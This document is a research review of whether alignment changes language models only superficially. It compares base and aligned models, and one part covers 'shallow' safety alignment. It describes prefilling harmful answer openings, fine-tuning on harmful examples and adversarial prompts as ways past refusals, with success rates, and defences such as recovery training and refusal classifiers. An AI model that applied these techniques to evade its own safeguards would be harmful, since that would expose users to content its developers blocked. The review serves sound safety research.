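Zhao and colleagues also found that Lin and colleagues' decoding settings mattered a great deal. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and a penalty on repeated tokens, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn without any examples, compared with 6.99 with URIAL and 8.06 for the aligned version. So with these settings, the base model could answer many questions passably without an assistant-like prefix. This is some evidence that agreement with the aligned model isn't all due to the prefix.

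The examples taught more than tone, though. When Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's answers but removed the questions, the scores hardly fell. When they paired each question with the answer to a different one, Mistral's score dropped to 5.04 and Llama-3.1 8B's to 5.69, both lower than with no examples. The base models apparently copied the mismatch between questions and answers along with the style. Adding good examples raised the scores, which levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. The best results came from adding examples chosen by their effect on the benchmark score. With URIAL's three examples and three more chosen this way, Llama-3.1 8B reached 7.81 on the first turn, about half a point short of its aligned version.

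### Could the base model have written the aligned answer?

Two good answers to the same question can have little in common, so a base model can score well without answering like the aligned one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) therefore measured how similar the answers were in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They took questions with more than one defensible answer, such as whether a controversial claim is true or who the greatest woman in history is, and tried to get Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to imitate their aligned versions by prompting alone.

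Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by reducing each to its set of word stems, then dividing the number of shared stems by the number that appeared in either or both answers. Llama-2-Chat's answers to the same question vary, so the target was the similarity between two of its own answers. On one set of questions the target was 0.34, and the base model reached 0.33 with the best prompts. On the other set the target was 0.36 and the base model reached 0.31. They conclude that alignment captures the useful part of what a base model can already do, but does not extend it.

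The comparison favored the base model in two ways. Lake and colleagues used whichever of its five attempts was most similar to the aligned answer, while the target was an average over pairs of aligned answers. More importantly, the best prompts included GPT-4's summary of the answer the base model was supposed to imitate. The base model did well at turning the summary into a full answer in the right style, but the summary had already supplied the content. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a base model can produce answers like these under the right conditions, but leaves open whether it would have found the content by itself. An aligned prefix raises the same problem because it also supplies part of the answer.

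### Retraining only the output layer

Chen and colleagues approached the question from inside the network. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They left all the other layers of the base model alone and trained only a correction to the output layer:

$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

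Here $f_b(x)$ is the list of numbers the base model computes from the text $x$, and $W_b$ is its original output layer. Training adjusts only $\Delta W$, to reduce the KL divergence from the aligned model's distribution to the modified base model's. Chen and colleagues call whatever $\Delta W$ can learn "superficial knowledge", because an output layer can favor some tokens over others but can't change how the network combines information from different parts of the text.

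They tested the result on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), on TruthfulQA, where they counted answers that were both true and informative, and on the harmful requests in AdvBench:

| Test and model size | Base | New output layer only | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, correct, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
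| TruthfulQA, true and informative, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

For the two sizes combined, the new output layer recovered 58 percent of the gain from alignment in maths and 78 percent in truthfulness. It also removed all the harmful answers and, in a further test, all the toxic ones. By contrast, fine-tuning the 7B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 66 to 84 percent. LIMA evidently taught the model to answer requests but not which ones to refuse, so a small set of good examples doesn't necessarily teach every part of an assistant's style.

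Most of what the output layer failed to recover was reasoning. On the bakery question, the modified base model had learned the aligned model's layout. It opened with "To find the total cost" and worked out all three products correctly, but still added them up to $894 instead of $694.

The KL divergence between the base and aligned models was highest over roughly the first ten tokens. The new output layer reduced it almost to zero there, but removed less of it later in the response. This suggests that the large early differences are easy to reproduce and that some of the small later ones are hard. A divergence profile shows how large each difference is, but not how much of the network had to change to produce it.

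Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to counting knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can read it off, since a small change elsewhere in the network might be just as simple. The output layer is not small either, with about 131 million weights in Llama-2 7B. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, it reached lower accuracy than other methods did with far less added information. Their objection weakens the case for calling the remaining knowledge "deep" more than it weakens Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer can reproduce refusals and much of the style but not all of the arithmetic.

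### More training data

If alignment only selects a format, more examples should stop helping once the model has learned the format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this by fine-tuning Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Scores kept rising with more data. They roughly followed a power law,

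$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, say, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Each further gain takes more data than the last, but there is no point at which the curve goes flat.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. In maths and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples increased to the full training set.

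Another of their experiments suggests why earlier studies might have missed this. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the maths copy 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time and the maths copy 0.24 percent. A model judging chat quality can evidently overlook wrong answers. This is a serious problem for LIMA's evidence and some reason to be wary of URIAL's scores, which also came from GPT models, though with separate factuality ratings.

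Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their data rule out the version in which a handful of examples is enough for a model to reach its best score. It is less clear whether the data show that fine-tuning adds new abilities, because a model that can already reason a little might need thousands of examples to do so reliably, and its score would rise in the same way.

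Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a similar reply, using models from 2025. They treat the target score as part of the definition of a task, so a task can need little added information for a good score and a great deal for the best one. On GSM8K, the base models they tested started between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. A program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, raised it to 78.4 percent, and even their longest programs did little better. Most of the shortest useful programs were prompts like URIAL's, while the longest stored new weights.

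On these numbers, both sides are partly right. Much of the gain on a grade-school maths test takes almost no information, so the ability must have been largely in place after pretraining. The last few points take much more, and nobody has shown whether the extra information brings out ability the model already had or adds new ability. The program lengths are also only upper limits, because a shorter program that nobody has found may do as well.

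### The same first choice with more confidence

Most of this work looks at a model's first choice or its finished answers, so it can miss changes in how much probability the alternatives get. The branching factor is one way to measure such changes. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token,

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $N$ is the length of the response and $p_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$. A branching factor of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. At the invented later position from the previous section, where both models have the same first choice, the base model's branching factor is 4.5 and the aligned model's is 1.1.

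Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated branching factors for Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. Alignment typically cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5, and at the start of a response it could cut it tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. They found the same pattern in OLMo-2 and Qwen models, although it was mildest in OLMo-2.

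The developers of OLMo-2 published the model at several stages of training, so Yang and colleagues could see when the narrowing happened. For story writing with the 7B model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42 percent. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, cut it by 21 percent. For the 13B model, SFT cut it by 15 percent and DPO by 26 percent, so neither stage always causes most of the narrowing.

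These estimates come from text that each model wrote itself, and the aligned model was given a chat-formatted prompt, so the different prefixes may account for part of the gap. Isolating the effect would require running both models over the same answer and comparing their entropies only at the unshifted positions.

Yang and colleagues' results on science and mathematics exam questions suggest that alignment leaves most of a model's first choices alone and removes probability from worse alternatives. With cautious sampling, which favors the most probable tokens, Llama-3-70B got 78.0 percent right and its aligned version 78.5 percent. With unrestricted sampling, which draws from the full distribution, the base model fell to 63.5 percent and the aligned version only to 75.9. Alignment does not always prevent a large drop, since the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0 to 50.5 percent.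 Zhao and colleagues saw something similar to the 70B result with Mistral 7B v0.2, whose quality depended heavily on the sampling temperature before alignment and very little afterwards.

More confidence is useful when the first choice is right, but alignment can also make a model more confident when it is wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at hard factual questions on which models tend to be confidently wrong. The first token of the correct answer was the base model's first choice in 4.1 percent of cases and the aligned model's in 3.8 percent. Alignment had hardly changed what the model got right, but had made it much more certain of the wrong token. A measure based on the correct token's rank would show almost no change, while a user who sampled several answers would lose the variety that might have revealed the model's uncertainty.

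Open-ended answers can vary less from sample to sample without containing less information. Lake and colleagues found that two answers by Llama-2-Chat to the same question shared about a third of their word stems, compared with 11 to 17 percent for the base model. The chat model's answers were also far longer, at 552 words against 149 on one set of questions. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side, while the chat model more often presented both. Most of the material that Lake and colleagues found only in the base model's answers was unhelpful. Much of the useful variety had moved from differences between answers into each answer, where a token-by-token comparison can't detect it.

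## Is refusal confined to the first few tokens?

When an aligned model refuses a harmful request, it usually does so in its first words. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse, and 96.1 percent of the responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The aligned model Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7 percent of its responses with "I am unable". Training can easily promote such short, predictable openings, and Qi and colleagues argue that this is most of what safety training does. They use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes the model's distribution mainly over the first few response tokens.

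### Giving a base model the opening words

If the opening does most of the work, a base model should become much safer once its response starts with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means fixing the first tokens of a response and letting the model continue from them. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The harmful share for the two base models was:

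| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they have just declined, and a base model can learn this from ordinary text. Shorter phrases such as "I cannot" leave more room to change direction, as in "I cannot recommend this, but". In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Qi and colleagues claim that "I cannot fulfill" makes a base model as safe as an aligned one. This is a slight overstatement, because 5.4 percent of the base Llama model's responses were still harmful, compared with none from the aligned model. In the 2025 conference version, they write of "similar levels" of safety.

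This experiment also helps separate the two readings of agreement between models. On its own, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to about two-thirds of these requests. Yet if researchers had it predict each token of an aligned model's refusal from the tokens before it, it would probably agree with most of the text after the opening phrase. That agreement would come from the prefix, so it would be very weak evidence of how the base model handles a harmful request on its own. The scores measure only harm, so they don't show how good the base model's refusals were.

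### Following a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of harmful answers from a third model. They used harmful answers because both models continue a refusal harmlessly, which makes refusals a poor test of whether training changed the later positions. For both the Llama and Gemma pairs, KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

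They write that most of the KL "budget" for safety alignment "is spent on the first few prefix tokens". The term "budget" comes from research on reward models, which treats distance from the starting model as something training uses up to gain reward. The term is helpful, but the curve isn't literally a budget, because the KL values at each token add up to a total for whole responses only on text that the aligned model wrote.

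A change at the first token can be enough to prevent a harmful answer in normal use. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if training brings the first token's probability close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, even if every other factor is 1. The model would then pass a standard safety test. But it could pass without having learned to refuse at the second token when the first already begins a harmful answer.

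A model that has begun to comply with a harmful request tends to continue. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1 percent of the time. The rate rose to 57.0 percent with 40 tokens, then fell to 47.9 percent with 160. These are very bad results, since the model gave no harmful answers without the harmful start. But around half of the responses still didn't receive the top harmfulness score, so safety training evidently had some effect beyond the opening.

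KL can be low later in a harmful answer even if the aligned model is still much more likely than the base model to refuse there. Suppose that at each position, the aligned model has a 2 percent chance of breaking off to refuse, while the base model has a 0.01 percent chance. This difference adds only about 0.09 nats of KL per position, which is small next to an early peak of 1 or 2 nats. Over 40 positions, though, the aligned model would refuse 55 percent of the time and the base model 0.4 percent. These numbers are invented, but small differences can add up in this way whenever the model has many chances to stop.

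### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the alignment deeper. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They call these safety recovery examples. People writing training data would rarely produce such texts, because they are incoherent, switching from an answer to a refusal partway through. Reinforcement learning is also unlikely to produce them, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal seldom reaches the middle of a harmful answer.

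To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$. Training minimised

$$0.2\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The first term rewards turning back, and the second holds ordinary answers in place.

KL from the base model rose substantially at the later positions of harmful answers. The conference version adds the warning that KL is neutral and can't show whether a model moved in a safer direction, so the evidence for safety has to come from behavior. The share of tests that ended in a harmful response fell on every attack that had worked often before:

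| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial prompts, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Requests in the form of code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

Performance fell only slightly. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the model's answers 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent, and scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests barely changed.

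The gains are largest on harmful starts, which is what the training examples contained, and smallest on requests in the form of code, which they didn't resemble. Depth mattered in the same way. Qi and colleagues trained further versions with different maximum values of $k$ and measured how often each gave a harmful response:

| Longest harmful start in training | 5 tokens in place | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
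|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training on starts of up to 5 tokens hardly helped with starts of 40 tokens. Training on starts of up to 25 tokens carried over much better to longer starts, and more than halved the rate even at 160 tokens. The model learned something more general than refusing at the trained positions, but its protection still weakened as the starts got longer.

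The effect of Qi and colleagues' recovery training weakens further in longer texts. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models on responses that began with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. At 500 tokens, models with the recovery training refused about 40 percent of the time on average. A version of Gemma-2-9B with this training refused in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0 to 1.3 percent for the original model. On one type of adversarial prompt, it did no better than the original, giving harmful responses in 94 percent of cases compared with the original's 92 percent.

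Part of the weakness may come from how Qi and colleagues built their model. Meta hasn't published its alignment data for Llama-2, so they had to add the recovery examples to an already aligned model, an approach they call "inherently sub-optimal". Their experiment shows that a model can be trained to recover, but it doesn't show how deep recovery could go in a model that learned it throughout alignment.

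### Protecting the opening tokens

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six updates. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models was largest over the first few tokens. This fits the idea that the first few tokens control whether the model refuses, but it doesn't prove that changes there caused the increase in harmful responses.

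They tested the cause by holding the opening tokens in place during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the training signal for each token $y_t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the original aligned model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token more probable than the original did. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how fast it shrinks. Once a token has become $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable, the weight is 0.24 if $\beta_t$ is 2 and still 0.95 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the rest.

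Fine-tuning on the harmful examples now raised the rate to only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for standard fine-tuning. Nearly all of this reduction came from the strong protection on the first five tokens, since the rate was 86.2 percent with the weak setting of 0.1 at every position. The strong setting at every position lowered the rate further, to 0.5 percent, but it prevented the model from learning much. After fine-tuning on grade-school maths, the model got 2.1 percent of problems right with the strong setting everywhere, compared with 37.4 percent when only the opening had strong protection.

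This is better evidence that the first few tokens matter than the KL profile alone, because the researchers changed how far the model's predictions at those positions could move and observed the effect on safety. The results for harmless fine-tuning are less convincing. Standard fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the harmful-response rate to 23.4 percent, while the new method kept it at 3.2 percent. But the new method also increased the size of the updates gradually over the first ten steps, and standard fine-tuning with this warm-up reached only 3.8 percent. Without the warm-up, the new method reached about 23 percent, so nearly all of the benefit in this case came from the warm-up.

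### Tokens the base model favors

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tried to locate the positions that safety training had missed. They measured KL divergence across about 20 positions of the responses to harmful requests from HEx-PHI. It fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 at the end. This matches the shape that Qi and colleagues found, though 0.5 nats is still a substantial difference.

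In the text, the base model is Llama-3.1-8B and the aligned model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Meta made Llama-3-8B-Instruct from an earlier base model, Llama-3-8B. If the researchers did use this pair, their figures mix the effect of alignment with the differences between two releases. The mismatch could also be a mistake in the text, because the caption of the KL curve mentions only Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fall in KL is plausible either way, but the exact values are less certain.

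Bach and colleagues introduce base-favored tokens, which are more probable in the base model than in the aligned one, as a more detailed indicator than KL. The most frequent were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks, quotation marks and common words such as "Why" and "Make". Few were harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues take these tokens as signs that safety training began a broad change in the model's style but did not finish it.

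That inference doesn't hold, because any two different distributions contain such tokens. With $p$ for the aligned model and $q$ for the base model,

$$\sum_v \big(q(v) - p(v)\big) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

If training raises the probability of one token, it must lower the probability of at least one other, which makes that token base-favored. In the five-word example used earlier to compare measures, alignment raised "Thank" from 0.05 to 0.70, and the other four words all became base-favored. If a model learned to refuse with near certainty, almost every token except its refusal token would be base-favored. Training therefore produces base-favored tokens whether or not it succeeds.

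The detection procedure can't identify complete training either. It subtracts the aligned model's raw scores from the base model's and always returns the $k$ tokens with the largest differences, for any pair of models and at any position.

Base-favored tokens are most common at the start of the response, where KL is highest and training changed the model most. After harmful starts, Bach and colleagues counted about 45 of them at the first positions and 35 at the later ones. For ordinary instructions, the counts were 30 and 25. The counts could still have been informative if they were highest where training had changed the model least. Bach and colleagues attribute the early tokens to "training contention" and the later ones to a weak training signal. With a separate explanation for each, almost any counts could support their theory.

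An appendix to an earlier version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that base-favored tokens became more frequent in all four models after further training that was supposed to complete the alignment. The appendix presents this as confirmation that the method works, but if these tokens mark unfinished learning, finishing it should make them rarer. The increase makes more sense if they mark only a difference from the base model, which the extra training enlarged.

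#### What the penalty shows

Bach and colleagues also tested the tokens by suppressing them while the model wrote. For each base-favored token, they replaced the aligned model's raw score $\ell_p(v)$ with

$$\ell_p(v) - \alpha\,\big(\ell_q(v) - \ell_p(v)\big)$$

where $\ell_q(v)$ is the base model's score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The more the base model prefers a token, the less likely the aligned model becomes to write it. With a short harmful start in place, this cut harmful compliance by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Scores on most general tests moved by a point or two at most, although one test on toxic language fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

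This dramatic result doesn't support the indicator. The penalty exaggerates the change that alignment made to these tokens. If alignment had taught the model nothing about safety at later positions, there would be no obvious reason for exaggerating the change there to produce safer text. The result suggests that the model already had some tendency to refuse after a harmful start, but that it was too weak to prevail. That is nearly the opposite of the claim that training never reached those positions. Alternatively, the penalty may have disrupted the harmful answers without producing proper refusals, which would also lower the compliance rate. The general tests wouldn't reveal this because they are mostly multiple-choice or short-answer.

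With the penalty, KL from the base model fell from about 10 nats at the start of the curve to 6 at the end. The penalty pushes the model away from the base model at every token, so it would produce a high KL whether or not the text was safe, though Bach and colleagues take the sustained gap as evidence of deeper safety. At 6 nats, a token from the penalised model is typically about 400 times as probable under that model as under the base model. An ordinary refusal would probably not show so large a gap after 20 tokens, because a base model readily continues a refusal once it has begun.

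The penalty requires running both models at once, so Bach and colleagues also built it into training. On longer harmful starts, compliance fell from 90.1 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1 to 16.4 percent for Qwen-3-8B. For Qwen-2.5-7B it fell by only about half, from 85.9 to 44.3 percent, although Bach and colleagues claim reductions of 96 to 98 percent across model families in their introduction. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance was 0.5 percent with their method and 0.8 percent with the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, so the added complexity helped little there.

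These results can't be attributed to the base-favored tokens alone, because the model also learned to imitate a teacher whose scores were 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which also exaggerates what alignment changed. The penalty in this version is also odd because it adds the square of each selected token's score to the training loss, which pulls positive scores down towards zero but pulls negative scores up.

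### Refusal late in a response

The models of 2023 and early 2024 are history, but the weakness outlived them. Zhang and colleagues tested aligned models from several developers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. On AdvBench, a harmful start of only 25 tokens cut the refusal rate of most models from nearly 100 percent to below 10. Claude Sonnet 4 held out longer, but it fell below 25 percent with 100 tokens. (Zhang and colleagues call these unmodified assistants "base models", though all of them have had alignment training.)

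Zhang and colleagues' figures look much worse than those of Qi and colleagues, partly because the two groups count differently. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for standard refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a failure to refuse. Qi and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score. A response that drifted into vague or useless text would therefore count as a failure in the first study but not as harmful in the second. The true rate at which models turn back is probably somewhere between the two. The studies also used different models and harmful texts.

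Zhang and colleagues found that a model can often recover without any further training. They took the chat-format marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserted it again in the middle of a harmful response and let the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contained a refusal, the system stopped the response, and if not, it discarded them and carried on. With 500 harmful tokens in place, Gemma-2-9B had the following refusal rates:

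| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified aligned model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Marker inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Classifier on the network's internal state | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 also went back above 95 percent after 500 harmful tokens. So the model can still refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful response, even when it shows no sign of doing so.

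This result fits shallow safety alignment rather well and does not show that alignment is deep. The marker signals the start of a new turn, so the refusal comes late in the text but within the first few tokens of a turn. The experiment shows that refusal depends more on whether the model is at a point where an assistant's reply normally begins than on a token's distance from the request. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to repeated training on refusals right after that marker.

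The last row of the table comes from a different kind of test. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell whether a response was harmful from the list of numbers the network computes at the inserted marker, which summarises the text so far. They used about 600,000 examples, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless responses. The classifier was more than 99.5 percent accurate on held-out examples, and it still detected nearly all harmful responses at 2,500 tokens, five times the maximum depth in its training data. The same kind of classifier did consistently worse when it used the numbers at the last ordinary token.

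Zhang and colleagues say that aligned models "inherently know" when they are writing something harmful. The classifier shows only that the network's state contains enough information to separate harmful from harmless text, and 500 tokens of harmful instructions provide plenty of evidence for that distinction. A base model might contain much of the same information, since telling kinds of text apart helps predict them. Running the test on base models would show how much alignment adds. Having this information also does not ensure that a model refuses. A DeepSeek model refused less reliably than others when the marker reappeared, even though the classifier identified almost all of its harmful responses.

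The classifier looks like a strong safeguard, although the system stops a response only after some harmful tokens may have reached the user. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing alarming words, the classifier raised false alarms in 0.4 percent of cases, while the inserted marker caused unnecessary refusals in 6.2 percent. The classifier also withstood later fine-tuning, still catching more than 99 percent after 1,000 updates on ordinary instructions. By contrast, 50 updates cut the refusal rate of Gemma with recovery training from 90 percent to 10 percent when 100 harmful tokens were already in its response. Unrelated training evidently erased the recovery behavior easily but left the information the classifier uses.

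Developers can also design a model to decide whether to refuse later in its response. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but its model first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. KL between versions of this model with and without safety alignment is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so the safety-related difference is still concentrated in a short stretch of text, but around the decision instead of at the opening. Both versions differ sharply from the original base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering at once.

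## Can a small model supply the difference?

Alignment training costs more for a large model than for a small one. If it mostly makes the same changes at every size, a developer could align a small model and apply its changes to a large base model. Two groups tested this idea with the same formula. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues call the method emulated fine-tuning (*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, 2023), and Liu, Han and colleagues call it proxy-tuning (*Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, 2024).

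The method uses a large base model, a small base model and the aligned version of the small one. All three share a vocabulary and read the same prefix. Let $q_L$ be the large base model's next-token distribution, $q_S$ the small base model's and $p_S$ the small aligned model's. The steered distribution is

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; q_L(v)\,\frac{p_S(v)}{q_S(v)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In logarithms, the method adds $\log p_S(v) - \log q_S(v)$, the change that alignment made to the small model, to the large model's $\log q_L(v)$. The software picks a token from the steered distribution, all three models read the longer text, and the process repeats. The large model's weights never change.

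Suppose there are only two candidates for the next word:

| | "Here" | "What" |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Small aligned model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Small base model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Steered large model | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Alignment made "Here" four times as probable in the small model and "What" a quarter as probable. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by 4 and 0.25 gives 0.40 and 0.225, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.64 and 0.36. "Here" is now the large model's most probable token, though by a smaller margin than in the small aligned model.

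If the two small models had given identical distributions, both ratios would have been 1 and the large model would have kept its 0.10 and 0.90. Steering therefore acts at only a few positions if the small models disagree at only a few. But for steering to have no effect, the small models have to agree on the probabilities, not just on the first choice. Suppose the small aligned model gives two words 0.90 and 0.10, the small base model gives them 0.60 and 0.40, and the large base model gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The position is unshifted for the small pair because both models rank the first word highest, yet steering changes the large model's probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20 and reverses its first choice.

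Mitchell and colleagues derive the formula by treating alignment as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $r$ is the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, the best possible model is known exactly:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

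The log ratio of an aligned model to its base therefore acts as a reward, and emulated fine-tuning applies the small model's reward to the large base model. This works for any aligned model, including one that had only SFT, because the reward can always be calculated from the two distributions. For the same reason, the derivation can't guarantee that training the large model directly would have produced the same reward. The derivation also applies to whole responses, so normalising at each token is an approximation that ignores which later responses each token makes possible.

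### Steering at every token

Mitchell and colleagues tested two ways of combining large and small models. Up-scaling adds a small model's alignment difference to a large base model, and down-scaling adds a large model's difference to a small base model. They tested three model families on everyday requests and on questions from Reddit, with GPT-4 as the judge. Up-scaling achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factuality from the small aligned model to the large aligned model. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness.

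One example shows how this can work. When asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, the small aligned model tended to answer with a place but lacked the knowledge to give the right one. The large base model had the facts but tended to give other information, such as his year of birth. The steered model gave the right city.

The 70 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. GPT-4 flagged errors in about half of the answers, so agreement by chance would have been about 50 percent. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them.

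Liu and colleagues steered Llama-2 70B with the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model:

| Test | 70B base | 7B aligned | 70B steered | 70B aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school maths, correct | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
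| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that steering closed 88 percent of the gap between the 70B base and aligned models on average, and 91 percent for the 13B models. These figures make the transfer look more complete than it was. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone would have closed about 76 percent of the 70B gap, because a small assistant already does well on toxicity and open-ended instructions. In maths, steering closed only about half of the gap. The last row also raises the average, because the steered model did better there than the aligned one. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that steering preserves.

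To see which tokens the steering affected, they measured how much it raised the probability of each chosen token in the 13B model. In TruthfulQA answers, the largest increases were for words such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While". In maths answers, the average increase was 0.131 to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 to the right. They take this as evidence that alignment affects reasoning and style more than knowledge. The maths result is reasonable evidence for the claim about reasoning, since the left side sets out what to calculate. The smaller increase on the right is partly due to the prefix, which by then contains the whole calculation.

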